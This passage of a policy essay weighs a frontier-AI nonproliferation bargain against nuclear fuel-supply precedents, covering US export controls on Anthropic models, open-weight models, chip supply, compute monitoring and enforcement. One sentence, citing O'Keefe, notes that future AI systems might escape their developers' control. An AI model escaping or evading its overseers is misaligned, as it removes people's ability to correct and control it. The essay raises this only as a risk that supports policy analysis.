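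The US order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears, because Washington had in effect used what some called a "kill switch" (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* predicted that the shock might benefit Europe by prompting investment that a gradual loss of access would not have.

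The United States caused a similar effect when it stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974, but reactor owners had years to adjust and could store fuel. A foreign company can immediately cut off an AI service that runs on its computers.

Open-weight models are frontier AI's closest equivalent to a nuclear fuel reserve. On December 1 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which by Raschka's measure performs about as well as Fable 5, one of the two models that Washington barred foreigners from using in June. Anyone who downloaded Ergo can keep it whatever Washington does next. But like the fuel banks, open-weight models are available to states that have promised nothing, so they give those states no reason to sign an agreement. The supply also depends on companies continuing to publish weights, and the companies with the top-ranked open models are mostly Chinese. According to Mozilla's *The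 State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### The other nuclear conditions

The UAE and Taiwan gave up enrichment when they had no plants to close. Most governments likewise have no frontier AI to shut down, so they should lose little by making a similar promise. A clause that applies only at the frontier would also allow most of what they now build. Mozilla describes a Swiss national model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released in full, and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM is intended mainly for Arabic. Neither would breach the draft clause unless it came within a year of the best models.

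But governments are starting to build AI that such a bargain could require them to give up. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, and cites distrust of American technology and of the American government as a leading reason. South Korea's target of nearly matching the leading foreign models would breach the draft clause. If the nuclear cases are a guide, governments are far easier to persuade before they publicly set such a target.

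Frontier AI is easier to detect than enrichment in some ways and harder in others. Advanced chips are scarce, and a handful of companies make the best ones. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. According to Epoch figures in Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, about 10 percent to China, and about 18 percent to everyone else. A country that wants 10,000 advanced chips generally has to buy them from a supplier Washington can influence. A cluster that could finish a 10^25-operation training run in three months draws about 130 times as much power as the hidden centrifuge plant in the earlier calculation.

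Centrifuges alone would prove a breach, but data centres have thousands of legitimate uses, so an inspector who finds 5,000 chips still needs to know what they are computing. G42's pilot monitoring system might be a start. The November 2026 rule on remote access already covers Chinese developers' use of about 760 H100 chips, which on the same assumptions as before would take just over a year to do 10^25 operations. But Epoch finds that the amount of new computing capacity doubles every nine months, so there is more to monitor each year.

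States have no norm against building frontier AI, so a state that renounced it today would be the first. In 2009 the UAE could see itself as joining a large majority, since most countries with reactors buy their fuel abroad and nearly all have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No treaty mentions an "inalienable right" to frontier AI, so that argument would not arise. But the state would still ask why its neighbours were free to build, and the supplier would need to give every partner the same answer, which American officials never managed with enrichment.

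Washington can punish a breach by refusing to supply new chips, which owners of AI chips need every few years. But it can't disable chips already delivered or take back weights, so a state planning a breach could stock up first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that states care about their reputation for keeping agreements when they expect to go on trading with one another, and that it is uncertain how much a state with advanced AI would still want to trade with one that lacks it. If a supplier no longer wanted to trade, it might have little reason to keep its side of the bargain.

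June's order undermines this condition more than the stock of old chips does. The threat of losing access deters a government only if that government can keep access by behaving well. Britain lost Fable 5 for as long as everyone else did, though nobody had accused it of doing anything wrong.

### Whether a state should sign

The first reason to sign is that frontier models are overtaken quickly, whereas an enrichment plant runs for decades with much the same machines. By Raschka's figures, the best closed model in early December was the third in a series begun about six months earlier, and a free downloadable model had already matched the first. A state that spent heavily to catch up in June would have had to spend heavily again by December, against companies with many times its chips, while a state that bought access would have had each new model on release, apart from the 19 days.

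A state that builds frontier AI also has to protect it from theft. A national laboratory with a small budget would be an easy target for foreign spies, and a stolen copy of its model would put other countries at risk too. If O'Keefe is right that future systems may help people make biological weapons or escape their developers' control, then having fewer developers would reduce these risks, and countries without AI companies would benefit as much as those with them.

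Most states that signed would be giving up frontier AI they were never going to build, but their promises could still become valuable. The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium looked just as empty in 2009, and it has become valuable because the country now has four reactors, a good deal of money and a neighbour that wants to enrich. If training a capable model gets cheaper, an early promise might hold back a state that could later build one easily.

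All this has to be weighed against the value of access to frontier AI, which AI Frontiers calls an economic necessity for Europe in the long run. If so, the bargain is attractive but also alarming, because the supplier could threaten a customer's whole economy. Foreign enrichment suppliers have never had that kind of power over a country's offices, hospitals and laboratories.

An AI supplier would also learn more about its customer than a fuel company, which knows how much uranium the customer burns. A company that runs a model for a foreign government could in principle read every question officials ask it, unless the model runs on hardware that shields their data, and American officials could demand the records. The foreign government would probably keep its most sensitive work on a weaker model of its own, which the draft clause would still allow.

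Military use is another obstacle. O'Keefe warns that perceived security needs may lead governments to build frontier systems themselves, which the draft clause would forbid.
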